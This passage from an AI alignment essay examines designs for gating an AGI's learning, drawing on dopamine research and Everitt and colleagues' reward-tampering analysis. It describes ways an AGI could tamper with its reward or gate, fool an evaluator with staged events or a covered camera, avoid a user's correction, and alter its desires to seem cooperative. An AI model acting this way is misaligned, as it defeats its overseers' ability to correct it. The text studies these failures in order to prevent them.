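For a learning gate, this sequence gives the learner a great deal of influence. Dopamine activity falls below its usual level when an object turns out to be worthless, so the later phase can do more than end the early phase, and might even reverse any change the early phase began. If so, the innate signal guarantees no minimum amount of learning, and a learner that controlled the later signal could cancel almost any update. An engineer could guarantee a minimum by making changes from the early phase permanent, but every false alarm would also leave a permanent change.

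The early phase is also partly learned. In an experiment that Schultz cites, a visual signal for an unpleasant puff of air activated 16% of dopamine neurons when the signal for a reward was a sound. When the reward signal was also visual, the air-puff signal activated 65%, presumably because it resembled something the monkeys had learned to value. Takakuwa and colleagues add that even the earliest responses can reflect learned value if the signals are easy to tell apart, as with lights in different places.

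The sequence also depends on precise timing. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine, and Schultz speculates that this stretches the crude burst into the period when the value signal should arrive. Neurons receiving the dopamine would then respond to a meaningless stimulus as if it were a reward, which might contribute to addiction. A learner that could delay an artificial gate's second signal, even if it couldn't change the signal's content, could similarly prolong learning from false alarms.

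### Capping the learned signal

Instead of choosing between AND and OR, an engineer could let the innate detector set most of the learning rate and the learned detector adjust it within a fixed range:

G = (1 − c) × D + c × g

D is the innate gate, g is the learned gate, and c is the most the learned signal can change the rate. With c = 0.2, the learned signal can lower the rate from 1 to 0.8 when a face is in view and raise it from 0 to 0.2 when no face is.

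In the worked example, the average distance between this rate and the correct one is 0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 2.6% ≈ 11.7%. It rises to about 15% if the learner keeps its signal off and about 27% if the learner keeps the signal on. The cap therefore limits tampering in both directions, but it also discards most of what the learned detector could contribute. The colleague who supervises by email could raise the learning rate only to 0.2.

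Capping the rate also doesn't cap the total change. Suppose each correction at the full rate removes a tenth of an unwanted desire, so that seven corrections roughly halve it. With a face in view, a learner that holds its signal off can only raise that number to nine. But when nobody is around, a learner that holds its signal on lets harmful updates through at a fifth of the full rate, and enough of them will change its desires as much as updates at the full rate would.

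Limiting how strong a desire can become would address the total directly. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a version from Byrnes's earlier *Plan for mediocre alignment*. Engineers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the AGI and edit the value function to make it a very strong desire. They would then alter the learning algorithm so that this desire could never fade and no other could become comparably strong. The AGI could still acquire useful habits and minor preferences, but these could not outweigh the main desire. Byrnes has grown more pessimistic about this plan since he proposed it in 2023, because the problem of concept extrapolation remains unsolved. The limit keeps the desire strong but does not stop its meaning from changing.

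### A separately trained evaluator

A second network, trained apart from the learner like the learned judges of language models, could supply the informative signal instead.

How much a second network helps depends on whether the two networks make different mistakes. If the learned detector and the evaluator each independently miss 5% of the moments when learning should be on, they both miss only 0.25% of those moments. If both have learned from the same recordings, they may miss the same 5%, in which case the second network adds nothing. If an AGI wrongly concludes that its supervisor understands the task, its reports will also tend to support that conclusion, and an evaluator that relies on them will probably agree.

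Giving the evaluator its own cameras would make it less dependent on the learner, but could also give the learner more reason to deceive it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent has a reason to keep its observations accurate if it shares them with its reward function, because it also needs them to choose its actions. An AGI that taped a photograph over a shared camera would block its own view, but it could do the same to a camera that only the evaluator used and still see.

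The evaluator also has to keep learning to recognise new situations, and much of its new data will come from the AGI's own activity. The AGI could therefore stage events that teach the evaluator the wrong lesson. Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy for reward functions that people keep updating. The agent pursues the reward function people would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Nothing the agent does can change what people would have chosen in that case. An evaluator using this method would learn only what it would have learned if the AGI had behaved harmlessly. But working out what would have happened takes a lot of computation, and the method ignores any correction that people would not have made in the harmless case. These may include the most important corrections, because people often discover a problem only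 when an AGI does something new.

### Removing the motive to tamper

Everitt and colleagues doubt that engineers can rely on isolating or encrypting the reward process forever, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They look instead for designs in which tampering would not help the agent achieve its objective. In their account, an agent can change the reward function itself, for instance by editing its code or interfering with the feedback that trains it. It can also falsify the function's inputs, as a self-driving car would if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. A learning gate is vulnerable in the same two ways, since an AGI could alter how the gate works or what inputs it receives.

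They illustrate the first problem with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent switch the rewards itself. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets the rewards so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then pushes both into the goal area.

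The remedy is to make the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. The agent then no longer expects to gain from changing the function, because it would not use the new one to score the result. But an agent that anticipates how a correction will change its later actions still has a reason to prevent it. On the grid, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The earlier AGI had the same motive when it wanted to protect its project from an update.

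To remove this motive as well, the agent can plan as if its current reward function would guide all its future actions, even though it won't. It would then expect a project to go equally well with or without the update, so it would have no reason to block the update. On the grid, this agent doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. However, it also does nothing to protect a good reward function from accidents. It may also start work that it later undoes, such as moving rocks into the goal area and then clearing them out to make room for diamonds.

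To address false inputs, Everitt and colleagues build on a 2012 proposal by Bill Hibbard to base rewards on the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera still knows that there is no diamond, so it gets no reward. A gate based on beliefs would likewise be unaffected by a photograph in front of the lens, but the learner's thoughts could influence it.

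A brain-like AGI might break several of the assumptions that Everitt and colleagues state for their results. Their analysis covers agents that maximise a given reward function. A brain-like AGI would plan with a learned value function that may differ from the reward, so engineers would have to apply the remedy to its desires. It would already judge plans by its current desires, but its world-model would also learn how those desires were likely to change. To make it plan as if its desires would stay the same, engineers would have to keep this accurate prediction out of its planning without damaging the self-knowledge it needs for everything else.

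The results also assume that the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on the reward function itself. People often have desires about their desires, such as wanting to remain kind. An AGI with a similar wish would object to an update even if it ignored all of the update's effects on its future actions. Another assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. If operators or other AIs could inspect an AGI's desires, the AGI might want to change them to seem more cooperative, or to prevent a change that would worry people.

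Belief-based rewards depend on reading the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in one possibility as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and a fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresaw this might try to stop its world-model from changing. An agent that planned as if its model would never change would have no such motive, but the reward function could still misread its beliefs. Since a brain-like AGI's world-model would keep learning, engineers would have to keep updating whatever reads its beliefs.

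Even if all the assumptions held, removing the motive would prevent only tampering that serves a goal. The AGI in the earlier example had no such goal. It overrated an action because its thoughts after failures happened to turn the gate down. An engineer would still need to limit how far those thoughts could move the gate.
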